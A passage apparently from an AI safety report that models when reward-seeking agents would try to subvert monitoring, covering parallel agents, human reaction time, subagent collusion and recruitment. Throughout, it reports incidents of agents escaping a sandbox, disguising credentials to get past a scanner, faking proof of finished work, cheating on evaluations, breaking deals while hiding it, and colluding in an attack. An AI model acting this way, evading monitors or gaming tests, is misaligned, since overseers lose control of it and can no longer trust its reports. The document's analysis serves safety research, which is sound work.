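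The table assumes that nobody notices the search. Suppose instead that in each hour there is also a 2% chance that somebody notices and cuts the agent off for good. Even with unlimited time, the agent then has only a 5/7 chance, or about 71%, of finding the next credential before being cut off, and about a 36% chance of finding three. A deadline lowers both chances. In the earlier calculation, a reward seeker that expected 0.6 from honest work and −1 from a failed attempt needed a chance of success above 80% for subversion to be worth attempting. With this much monitoring, the search would not be worth the risk in an episode of any length, even with one credential missing. If the task is impossible, so that honest work earns 0, the agent needs only a chance above 50%, and searching for one or even two missing credentials could be worth the risk in a long enough episode.

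## Speed and parallel agents

In the payroll example, one agent searching for three missing credentials had a 70% chance of finding them all within three days. If a hundred agents search at once, each in a different place, and share whatever they find, the chance of finding the next credential within an hour rises from 5% to over 99%, and the chance of finding all three within three hours is 98%. A three-hour episode with a hundred agents is therefore more dangerous here than a three-day episode with one, even though each agent searches no better than before.

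### How many actions fit in an hour

The number of actions that a group of agents can take is

$$N = r \times n \times T$$

where r is the number of actions per agent per minute, n is the number of agents, and T is wall-clock time in minutes. An agent that acts every 30 seconds, as in the payment task, has r = 2. The table uses two group sizes from practice. Sixty-four agents worked at once on a large software project in May 2026, and Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents at once.

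| Agents | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 actions | 20 | 120 |
| 64 | 128 | 1,280 | 7,680 |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 3.6 million |

An agent that takes 120 actions an hour works five times as fast as a person who takes 192 actions in an eight-hour day. In one hour, 64 such agents take as many actions as that person takes in 40 days. The 40-day figure is an upper estimate, because agents that spend half their time waiting for programs to finish take half as many actions.

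Mallen asks whether an episode holds enough actions for a takeover, and the answer therefore depends on N. A developer who shortens the episode from a day to an hour but raises the number of agents from one to 64 almost triples N.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock-trading software has sometimes acted faster than its owners could follow. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, Knight's program should have filled 212 small customer orders. Instead, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

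The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, but Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. On the eighth server the switch still turned on Power Peg, which kept buying and selling long after it had filled the orders.

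Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Its computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such emails. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

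Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there too. No automatic rule halted the trading, which ended only when Knight stopped sending orders.

Knight's staff noticed the trouble early, so most of the delay came from working out what was wrong and what to do. Even if they had stopped the program within five minutes, it would have made over 400,000 trades at its average rate. The program already had all the access it needed, and no trade had to wait for the one before it.

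### The flash crash

US share prices had already fallen on 6 May 2010 when they dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited version of the report's summary.

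At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, when it sold partly by hand and took price and time into account.

Other programs made the problem worse. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster when volume rose. The price of the contracts fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

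At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, though the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds gives a person little time to react, so other programs probably handled many of these orders.

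Automatic pauses also did some damage that afternoon. Many trading firms' software stopped trading when prices moved too far, and in many individual stocks it did so at around the same time. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

### An espionage campaign with few human decisions

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that relied on AI agents and made the case public in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

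Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking at a target to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. At those ratios, one person could keep up with about 20 to 30 such tasks at once.

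At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later. The lower rate is still far beyond what human hackers could manage. Sixty-four agents would make requests at about that rate if each acted once every 30 seconds.

Claude's work was fast but unreliable. Its reports included supposedly obtained passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to establish its full extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

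These are the company's own estimates and cover only its own model. The campaign is also poor evidence about the goals of AI models, because the operators had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. It does show that people can direct a long series of attacks with only a few minutes of attention at a time.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents can reach similar speeds on legitimate work. Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. In his July post *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

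Sumner organised the work into about 50 workflows, which are loops that give tasks to agents and collect the results. Up to 64 agents worked at once. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines per minute, and in the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, or about one every five seconds. A person who spent a minute on each set would have needed more than 11 hours to check that hour's work.

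Other agents did most of the checking. Two reviewers, told to assume the code was wrong, examined each writer's changes without seeing the writer's reasoning. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. For example, he found that agents assigned to make the code compile were replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He gave the reviewers a new rule, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

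The peak speed overstates how fast the whole project went. At 1,300 lines per minute, 535,496 lines would take about seven hours to write, but Sumner notes that none of the code worked at that stage. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compile errors and get Bun's existing tests to pass on six platforms. The translation succeeded partly because the agents could use those tests to find what was still broken. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge of the result.

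### When subagents share an episode

Running many agents increases what can happen within one episode only if the agents belong to the same episode. It is not always clear whether subagents, which another agent starts and directs, belong to the same episode as that agent. Under Mallen's definition, this depends on which agents share a reward.

Suppose a main agent divides the payment system among 20 subagents, and the developer gives all 21 agents one score for the finished system. They share one episode, like the ten copies that wrote a program together. If the subagents work side by side for ten minutes, they complete 400 actions, which would take a single agent more than three hours. A ten-minute limit on each subagent would not limit the episode either, because the main agent could start more of them.

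The developer could instead score each subagent on tests for its own part. Each one then has its own episode, and a reward-seeking subagent cares only about whether its own tests pass. It has no reason to help with a plan that would raise the main agent's score an hour later, or to avoid a shortcut that passes its tests but breaks the rest of the system. The main agent then has to manage subagents that care about their own scores rather than its goals, just as the developer has to manage the main agent.

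Some developers may train only the main agent and use a fixed model for the subagents. The subagents then receive no reward in that training run, and the main agent can treat them as tools. The main agent's episode includes the consequences of what it gets them to do. But if the fixed model became a reward seeker in earlier training, a subagent may still pursue the score it imagines its own small task will get.

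A developer could also mix shared and separate rewards. Say that a subagent's reward is w times the score for the whole system plus (1 − w) times the score for its own part. By writing placeholder code, it can raise its own score from 0.6 to 1, but this lowers the expected score of the whole system from 0.7 to 0.4. It gains from the shortcut if

$$0.4\,(1-w) > 0.3\,w$$

which is true when w is below about 0.57. Giving the subagent a large enough stake in the shared result therefore stops it from taking the shortcut.

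The same stake gives the subagent a reason to keep quiet when other agents cheat. Suppose the main agent plans to tamper with the final tests, which would raise the system's score from 0.7 to 1. Keeping quiet is worth 0.3w to the subagent, so if the developer gives a reward of 0.1 for a report, the subagent reports the plan only if w is below a third. With these numbers, no value of w makes the subagent both work honestly and report the tampering. At w = 0.6, the reward for a report would have to be more than 0.18, and higher rewards also make false reports more attractive.

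Sumner kept Bun's writer and reviewer agents in separate sessions because he thinks an agent that has written code tends to favor accepting it. He wasn't training the agents, so they had no reward to share. If a developer trained such a team with one score for the finished program, the reviewers would have no reason to report a bug that the final tests would miss.

Agents in separate sessions can still act together. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during the July attack on the company Hugging Face.

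### What more agents cannot speed up

Some steps have to wait for others. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n agents and the rest must run in sequence, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

By Amdahl's law, if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, 100 agents finish it about 9.2 times as fast as one agent, and no number of agents can finish it more than 10 times as fast. If 99% can be done in parallel, 100 agents are about 50 times as fast. The formula assumes that the agents do not slow each other down.

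Bun's agents got in each other's way at first. Two minutes into translating all the files, some agents ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents between four copies of the code, because the disk didn't have room for a copy per agent. Even then, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of space and crashed several times during testing.

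Waiting for people also causes delay. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 hours of agent work, 99% of which can be done in parallel, and also needs 20 replies from people, which come one after another and take a day each. With 30,000 agents, the work takes about ten hours and the replies take 20 days. Agents can shorten the wait when any one of many people could give the reply. If each person independently has a 5% chance of answering within an hour, an agent that writes to 100 people has about a 99% chance of at least one answer by then. A reward seeker with a deadline also has a reason not to ask anyone, like the agent that deleted old backups because it could not wait for more disk space.

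Adding agents does less to speed up physical processes. A parcel that takes two days to arrive takes two days however many agents are waiting for it, and the same applies to growing cells in a laboratory or building a data centre. Many agents can run experiments side by side, but they cannot start the second experiment in a series until the first has finished. Large groups of agents therefore shorten attacks on computer systems much more than plans that depend on factories, laboratories or winning people's trust. A takeover might need both kinds of work, so it would take at least as long as its slowest sequence of steps.

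### Is human reaction time the right yardstick?

A short episode can still be unsafe. The harm agents can do before someone stops them depends on how many actions they can take in that time, and for some harms one action is enough. Nobody could have reacted in time to the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, although an undo period would have let the owner reverse it.

Reaction time matters more when the harm takes many actions. In the earlier example with monitoring, the hourly chances were 5% for finding a credential and 2% for somebody noticing, which gave an agent with unlimited time a 5/7 chance (about 71%) of finding the credential first. Suppose that n agents search at once, so that both chances grow in proportion, and that people need D hours after noticing to stop them. The agents' chance of success becomes

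$$P = 1 - \tfrac{2}{7}\,e^{-0.05\,nD}$$

Here 2/7 is the chance that somebody notices before the agents find anything, and the last factor is the chance that the agents still find nothing during the delay. The table compares a five-second delay, the length of the pause in the flash crash, with the 45 minutes Knight took.

| Agents | Stopped at once | Stopped after 5 seconds | Stopped after 45 minutes |
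|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| 10 | 71% | 71% | 80% |
| 100 | 71% | 72% | 99% |

If monitoring stops the agents immediately, adding more of them does not improve their chance of success, because a larger group searches faster but attracts attention faster by the same factor. A slow response helps a single agent very little but helps a hundred agents a great deal. Suppose reward-seeking agents share a reward, the credential gives them control of their score, and the payoffs are the same as before, so subversion is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 80%. A hundred such agents would attempt it if people took 45 minutes to respond, but not if an automatic system stopped them immediately.

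Human reaction time is a useful measure when a person has to notice the harm and stop it, as long as it is multiplied by the number of agents and their speed. It is less useful when an agent needs a person's approval before acting, because a slow reviewer then slows the agent too. However, a reviewer who has to approve 695 changes an hour will probably stop reading them. Shortening the episode does little in the example above. Cutting it from a week to an hour leaves a hundred agents with a 99% chance of success against people who need 45 minutes to respond, while an automatic stop reduces that chance to 72%.

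## How agents behave as tasks get longer

The hundred agents searching for credentials had a plan from the start. Most agents just try to do their task, but they may misbehave more often when the task is long. A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to misbehave, even if its propensity to misbehave (the chance that it does so at a given step) stays the same. That propensity may also rise as the task goes on.

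### More chances or worse odds

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something forbidden at each action, independently of its other actions. The chance that it does so at least once in N actions is

$$P = 1-(1-0.001)^N$$

This comes to 2% for a task of 20 actions, 43% for the 570 actions of the payment task, and 99.3% for 5,000 actions. A model that looks safe in short tests could therefore misbehave in nearly every long run, even if its chance of misbehaving on each action stays the same.

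A developer could easily mistake a higher rate of cheating in longer runs for a change in the model. If a model cheats in 2% of its 20-action runs and 30% of its 500-action runs, it is less likely to cheat per action, on average, in the longer runs, because a constant rate per action would lead it to cheat in about 40% of them.

Actions in the same run are not independent, because they share a task, instructions and a history. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of misbehaving at each action on the one task in ten that it cannot finish within the rules, and never misbehaves on the others. The average is 0.1% per action, and the chance of misbehaviour in a 20-action run is about 2%, roughly the same as if every action had an independent 0.1% chance. But in a run of 5,000 actions the chance is 10%, compared with 99.3% if the actions were independent.

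Early actions also affect later ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents can rarely detect and undo a wrong conclusion they reach deep into a long task, so the mistake carries through the rest of the run.

The rate of misbehaviour doesn't show its cause. In the leap-year repair, an agent might edit the test file because it wants the reward of 1, because it took the user's instruction to make all twelve tests pass too literally, or because it lost track of which file it was supposed to change. Episode length directly limits only the agent that wants the reward, since the other two aren't calculating when a plan will earn reward.

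### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its long-running model often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught the new behavior. The examples in OpenAI's account seem to have different causes.

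The model's public post on GitHub came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. It then followed the contest's instructions, rather than OpenAI's, on where to post the result. Earlier models had failed to get through the sandbox and given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

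This looks most like literal obedience to the wrong instructions. A reward seeker might have done the same if it thought its score depended on the submission, but the account does not show what the model expected.

Another case looks more like reward seeking. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them from the evaluation system. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. Copying a solution raises the score without solving the problem, so a model that cared only about solving the problem would have had less reason to do this. However, the model told the user that it was trying to get around the scanner. If it was seeking reward, it apparently didn't expect this admission to reduce its reward.

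OpenAI describes persistence mainly as giving a model more opportunities to misbehave. But it also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which would make misbehaviour more likely at each step. When OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either effect.

### Watching whole trajectories

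After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. Many existing controls check one action at a time, and each step of the attempt to copy other systems' solutions could have looked acceptable alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

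OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, every command the model ran was hanging, so it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. That attempt timed out before doing anything. It seems to have been clumsy troubleshooting, with no sign of a plan.

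OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It did not publish the share of cases the monitor catches, and the replays are an imperfect test because the model does not always misbehave again in the same situation.

Long runs are also harder to judge. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models review other agents' work step by step. On the longest quarter of the runs, the models' accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points at judging single steps and by about 11 to 22 points at finding the first mistake. If a monitor finds the first mistake late, the agent has more time to act on it.

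METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes. Since current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to do what the researcher did.

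### Cheating on METR's tests

This work was part of METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

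Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes several cases of agents misrepresenting their work. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that it had finished the task. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so the result would not look suspiciously precise. Each agent had to know what it was hiding, so confusion alone does not explain what they did.

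Secure AI Now also reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR describes its figure as a minimum, measured among runs that appeared successful on tasks that take people many hours. This share can rise with task length even if agents do not cheat more often. Suppose an agent succeeds by cheating in 4 of every 100 runs, whatever the task length. If it also succeeds honestly in 76 of every 100 runs on short tasks but only 21 on long ones, cheating accounts for 5% of its successes on short tasks and 16% on long ones.

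METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. One would expect this pattern from reward seekers, but a schemer that wanted power in ten years would also try to leave no such cases for METR to find.

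Cheating also made it hard to measure one model's capabilities. METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
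| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If the model had an independent 50% chance of cheating in each run, it would cheat in all six of METR's runs for only about one task in 64. The missing data therefore suggest that certain tasks made cheating very likely, as in the earlier example where only one task in ten led the model to misbehave.

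METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. In at least one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This fits reward seeking better than confusion, though a model might also do it if it thought the task allowed any means.

METR takes some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because it thinks a company able to detect this misbehavior would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

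### Telling an agent not to stop

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested whether persistence itself makes agents break rules. They gave four models three tasks that no agent could complete within the documented rules. In one, the agent had to bring a collection of records under a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records that the company was legally required to keep. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

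In the persistent version, the agent had instructions to see the task through. If it tried to stop before reaching the target, it received a message to keep going, up to six times. The share of runs in which the agent broke a rule rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. The one commercial model in the study broke a rule in 27.1% of runs with the extra instructions and in none without them.

The repeated messages also gave the agents more chances to break a rule. An agent with a 29.2% chance of breaking a rule on each try would have a 50% chance of breaking at least one within two tries and a 65% chance within three, so extra tries alone could explain the average increase. They explain the commercial model's result less convincingly, because even if its real chance were 2% per try, it would have only about a 13% chance over seven tries.

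The researchers then added a simulated user to the persistent version, who replied each time the agent finished a step. With the three other models, all openly available, the agent broke rules in 65.3% of runs when the user told it to carry on and said he trusted it, and in 41.7% when he asked why it was confident in what it had just done. Users may become less likely to ask such questions as they gain experience. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

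Asking the agent to keep a written record of its reasons also helped when no user was present, reducing violations from 51.4% to 35.4%. However, one of the three models tested this way, gpt-oss-20b, did not improve.

The agents seem mostly to have been following instructions literally, since the user had told them to finish and the rule was in a separate document. The researchers offered no reward, though a model that always assumes it is in training might have imagined one. The study also varied the agents' persistence but not the length of their tasks. Lee and colleagues do not claim that persistence from a prompt is the same as persistence from training, the kind OpenAI's model had.

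### Forgetting the rules

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) independently supports OpenAI's observation that models forget instructions on long runs. It compared rules that prohibit an action with rules that require one. As the conversation grew longer, agents increasingly broke the prohibitions but kept following the requirements. For example, they still began their replies with a required status line nearly 100% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four models for which the researchers had detailed data. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule.

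This is evidence that propensity can rise with episode length, and the cause is forgetting. Forgetting can also mislead a supervisor, because an agent that still writes its status line correctly may have stopped following the rule against sending data outside the company.

Long tasks may also make a reward seeker more likely to cheat because agents succeed less often on them. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how often agents succeeded as the number of steps that depend on one another rose from 2 to 32. Each doubling multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. When the agent could see only a limited part of the history, each doubling halved the odds. The decline seemed to come from the number of steps rather than the amount of text.

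Suppose an agent succeeds honestly 90% of the time on a 2-step task. At those rates, it succeeds 61% of the time on a 32-step task, or 36% if it can see only part of its history. In the earlier calculation with a penalty of 1 for failed subversion, a reward seeker with a 90% chance of honest success would attempt subversion only if the attempt had more than a 95% chance of working. That threshold falls to about 80% when the chance of honest success is 61%, and to 68% when it is 36%. So a reward seeker could become more willing to cheat as tasks get longer, even if it remembered every rule and its goals had not changed.

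### A year of selling drinks

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, gives a model a much longer task. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the current version. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. It finds products online and negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. One simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time, so it has to keep notes. Its instructions emphasise maximising profit.

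In the test where Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed, all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others had agreed.

In a market like this, whether undercutting pays depends on how much time is left. Suppose all customers buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly among machines with the same price. Keeping the agreement earns each model about 22 cents per customer, and undercutting it earns 64 cents until the rivals notice. If they take a week to notice and then start a price war that wipes out all profits, undercutting pays only when less than about three weeks of the year remain. Sol either expected a milder response or didn't plan that far ahead.

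According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 broke one of its agreements and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. It also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered rivals discounts if they let it influence their retail prices. It ignored customer complaints that called for refunds.

This conduct is too organised to be simple confusion, but it could come from either reward seeking or literal obedience. The model is told to make a profit and is scored on money, so both motives favour the same conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models want to misbehave when their training environment rewards it, but make excuses because they do not want to think of themselves as bad. This is the company's interpretation, and the benchmark does not test it.

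Futurism reports that, in one earlier incident, Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The model may have lied, or it may have lost its record of what it had done.

Some models behave much better on the same task. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models but also earned less money. Honest behaviour does not always reduce earnings, though. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its round by charging lower prices.

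Every run lasts a simulated year, so these comparisons show that models differ, but not whether any model misbehaves more often as the year goes on. TechFeed reports that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doesn't find it reassuring that the business was simulated, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from the real world.

### Do long failures have a purpose?

Some evidence suggests that failures on longer tasks become less purposeful. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same problems and split their errors into two parts:

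$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that remains when you average over all attempts, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Suppose a model fails 3 of the 12 tests in the leap-year repair on every attempt. Its error is 3/12, or 0.25. If it always fails the same three tests, all the error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0%. If it fails three random tests each time, each test fails a quarter of the time. The squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, the variance is 0.1875, and its error-incoherence is 0.1875/0.25 = 75%.

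Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks being harder could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. This result may still partly reflect the problems, if some of them allow many plausible mistakes to anyone who thinks about them for long enough.

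Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance, but an agent acting in the real world often can't undo one attempt to try another.

Their result is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because in their tasks a high score meant almost the same thing as a good answer, so a model could not get one by doing something the researchers didn't want. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting errors could make up most of the mistakes of more capable models, because other sources of error would shrink. A reward seeker that edits tests whenever it can would make this kind of consistent error.

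*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects to how the paper measures incoherence. By that measure, a model that rarely makes mistakes would count as highly incoherent if those mistakes varied between attempts, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The critique accepts that the finding about longer tasks could have been an honest result on its own, and mainly disputes the conclusions about more capable AI systems. In reply, the Hot Mess researchers agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and said they had not studied whether the errors within a single run are related to one another.

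A failure can be unpredictable and still be purposeful while it is happening. Suppose a model breaks out of its sandbox in one run out of ten. Over many runs, 90% of its error is variance, so by this measure the behaviour looks like an accident. But in the run where it breaks out, the model may spend an hour working steadily towards one aim, as OpenAI's model did. A reward seeker's plan only has to hold together within the current run.

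Telling these cases apart would take closer study of individual incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to let independent researchers rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. For example, if an agent stopped bypassing restrictions once its training no longer rewarded doing so, reward would be a more likely explanation than confusion. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

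## Cooperation between episodes and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI allowed part of such an investigation after a group of its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 700 agents attacked together, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. The argument that a short episode limits harm assumes reward seekers in different episodes won't work together. If they do, a harmful plan can use the time and actions of the whole group.

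### Why separate reward seekers might not cooperate

Suppose a harmful plan takes 5,000 actions and an episode allows only 500. At least ten agents must work on it, and each gets its own score. An agent that wants only its own score has no reason to do a tenth of the work unless the finished plan raises that score before its episode ends. It would do better to report the others if the developer rewards reports. Mallen of Redwood Research calls this selfishness and considers it one of the main reasons to fear reward seekers less than schemers, whose copies all want the same outcome.

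This applies only to models that want reward on their own episode. A model that wants high reward for all its copies, now and in the future, has a goal beyond the episode, so its copies have as much reason to cooperate as a schemer's copies do.

### How cooperation could start anyway

Selfish agents may still help each other if they all face the same obstacle. Suppose ten agents have impossible tasks, and each has a 2% chance of discovering a way to cheat that would work on every task. If all ten share what they find, each agent's chance of passing rises from 2% to about 18%. Sharing barely hurts the agent that shares, because one agent's pass doesn't lower another's score.

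It is less clear that a selfish agent would do its share of the searching. If it only reads what the other nine find, its chance of learning the cheat is still about 17%. In a group of 700, the others are almost certain to find the cheat without it. A selfish agent would therefore keep searching only if it had nothing better to do, as when it can't earn anything by honest work. Mallen thinks that sufficiently capable reward seekers could also cooperate on a takeover that benefited all of them.

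Mallen thinks ambitious goals could spread through shared files and messages. Such goals would also give agents a reason to cooperate. His example of a trait spreading in this way is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. If one run in 100,000 developed an ambitious goal, a company that made 100,000 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one such run.

Researchers could test how easily one such agent recruits others. To test safeguards, they usually have a team of people play the misbehaving AI and control all its actions. Redwood Research proposes letting the team control only a small share of the actions, perhaps chosen at random, and seeing whether the team can cause a failure elsewhere.

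An ambitious agent, or a person outside the company, could also buy help with the late payments discussed earlier. Whether an agent accepts depends partly on what it could earn by reporting the plot. Say that reporting the plot earns an agent an extra reward of r now, the plot has a chance q of succeeding, and there is a chance m that the agent counts a score raised months later as its own reward. If the plotters promise a reward of 1, the agent does better by keeping quiet when

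$$q\,m > r$$

With r = 0.1 and m = 0.3, an agent that gives the plot a 50% chance of success keeps quiet, because its expected reward from the plot is 0.15, more than the 0.1 it would get for reporting. An agent that gives the plot a 20% chance reports it. The first recruits are therefore the hardest to win over, and each new recruit makes the promise more believable to the next. A developer can make the promise less attractive by raising the reward for reports, but this risks more false reports.

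A model might also respond to rewards that nobody has promised it. Whoever ended up in power could raise its old scores. They could also build many imitations of the model's situation and reward the copies that help, an idea called anthropic capture. If there were 99 imitations for every real case, a model that couldn't tell them apart would have reason to help even if nobody ever rewarded the real one. Mallen is quite uncertain about this, but he expects it to matter most in high-stakes work, where many people would want to influence the model and it might already suspect that the situation isn't real.

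As one defence, he suggests training several copies of the model in situations that look identical, with rewards designed by different people, and deploying only the copy that the developers rewarded. Ideally, that copy would respond only to the developers' incentives.

Finally, training could teach agents to cooperate. An agent that has learned to help on team projects with a shared score may keep helping when the scores are separate. Habit might also lead to cooperation when a reward seeker secretly starts a copy of itself that nobody monitors. The copy has no selfish reason to help, because nobody will score it, but Mallen thinks it might help anyway, or that the first agent would find a way around the problem.

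### Tens of thousands of agents on one benchmark

The agents in the July attack were taking a test called ExploitGym. It gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of data called the flag. The test's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the flag can't be obtained through the specified flaw. They hadn't intended this, and an agent with one of those tasks could not pass honestly.

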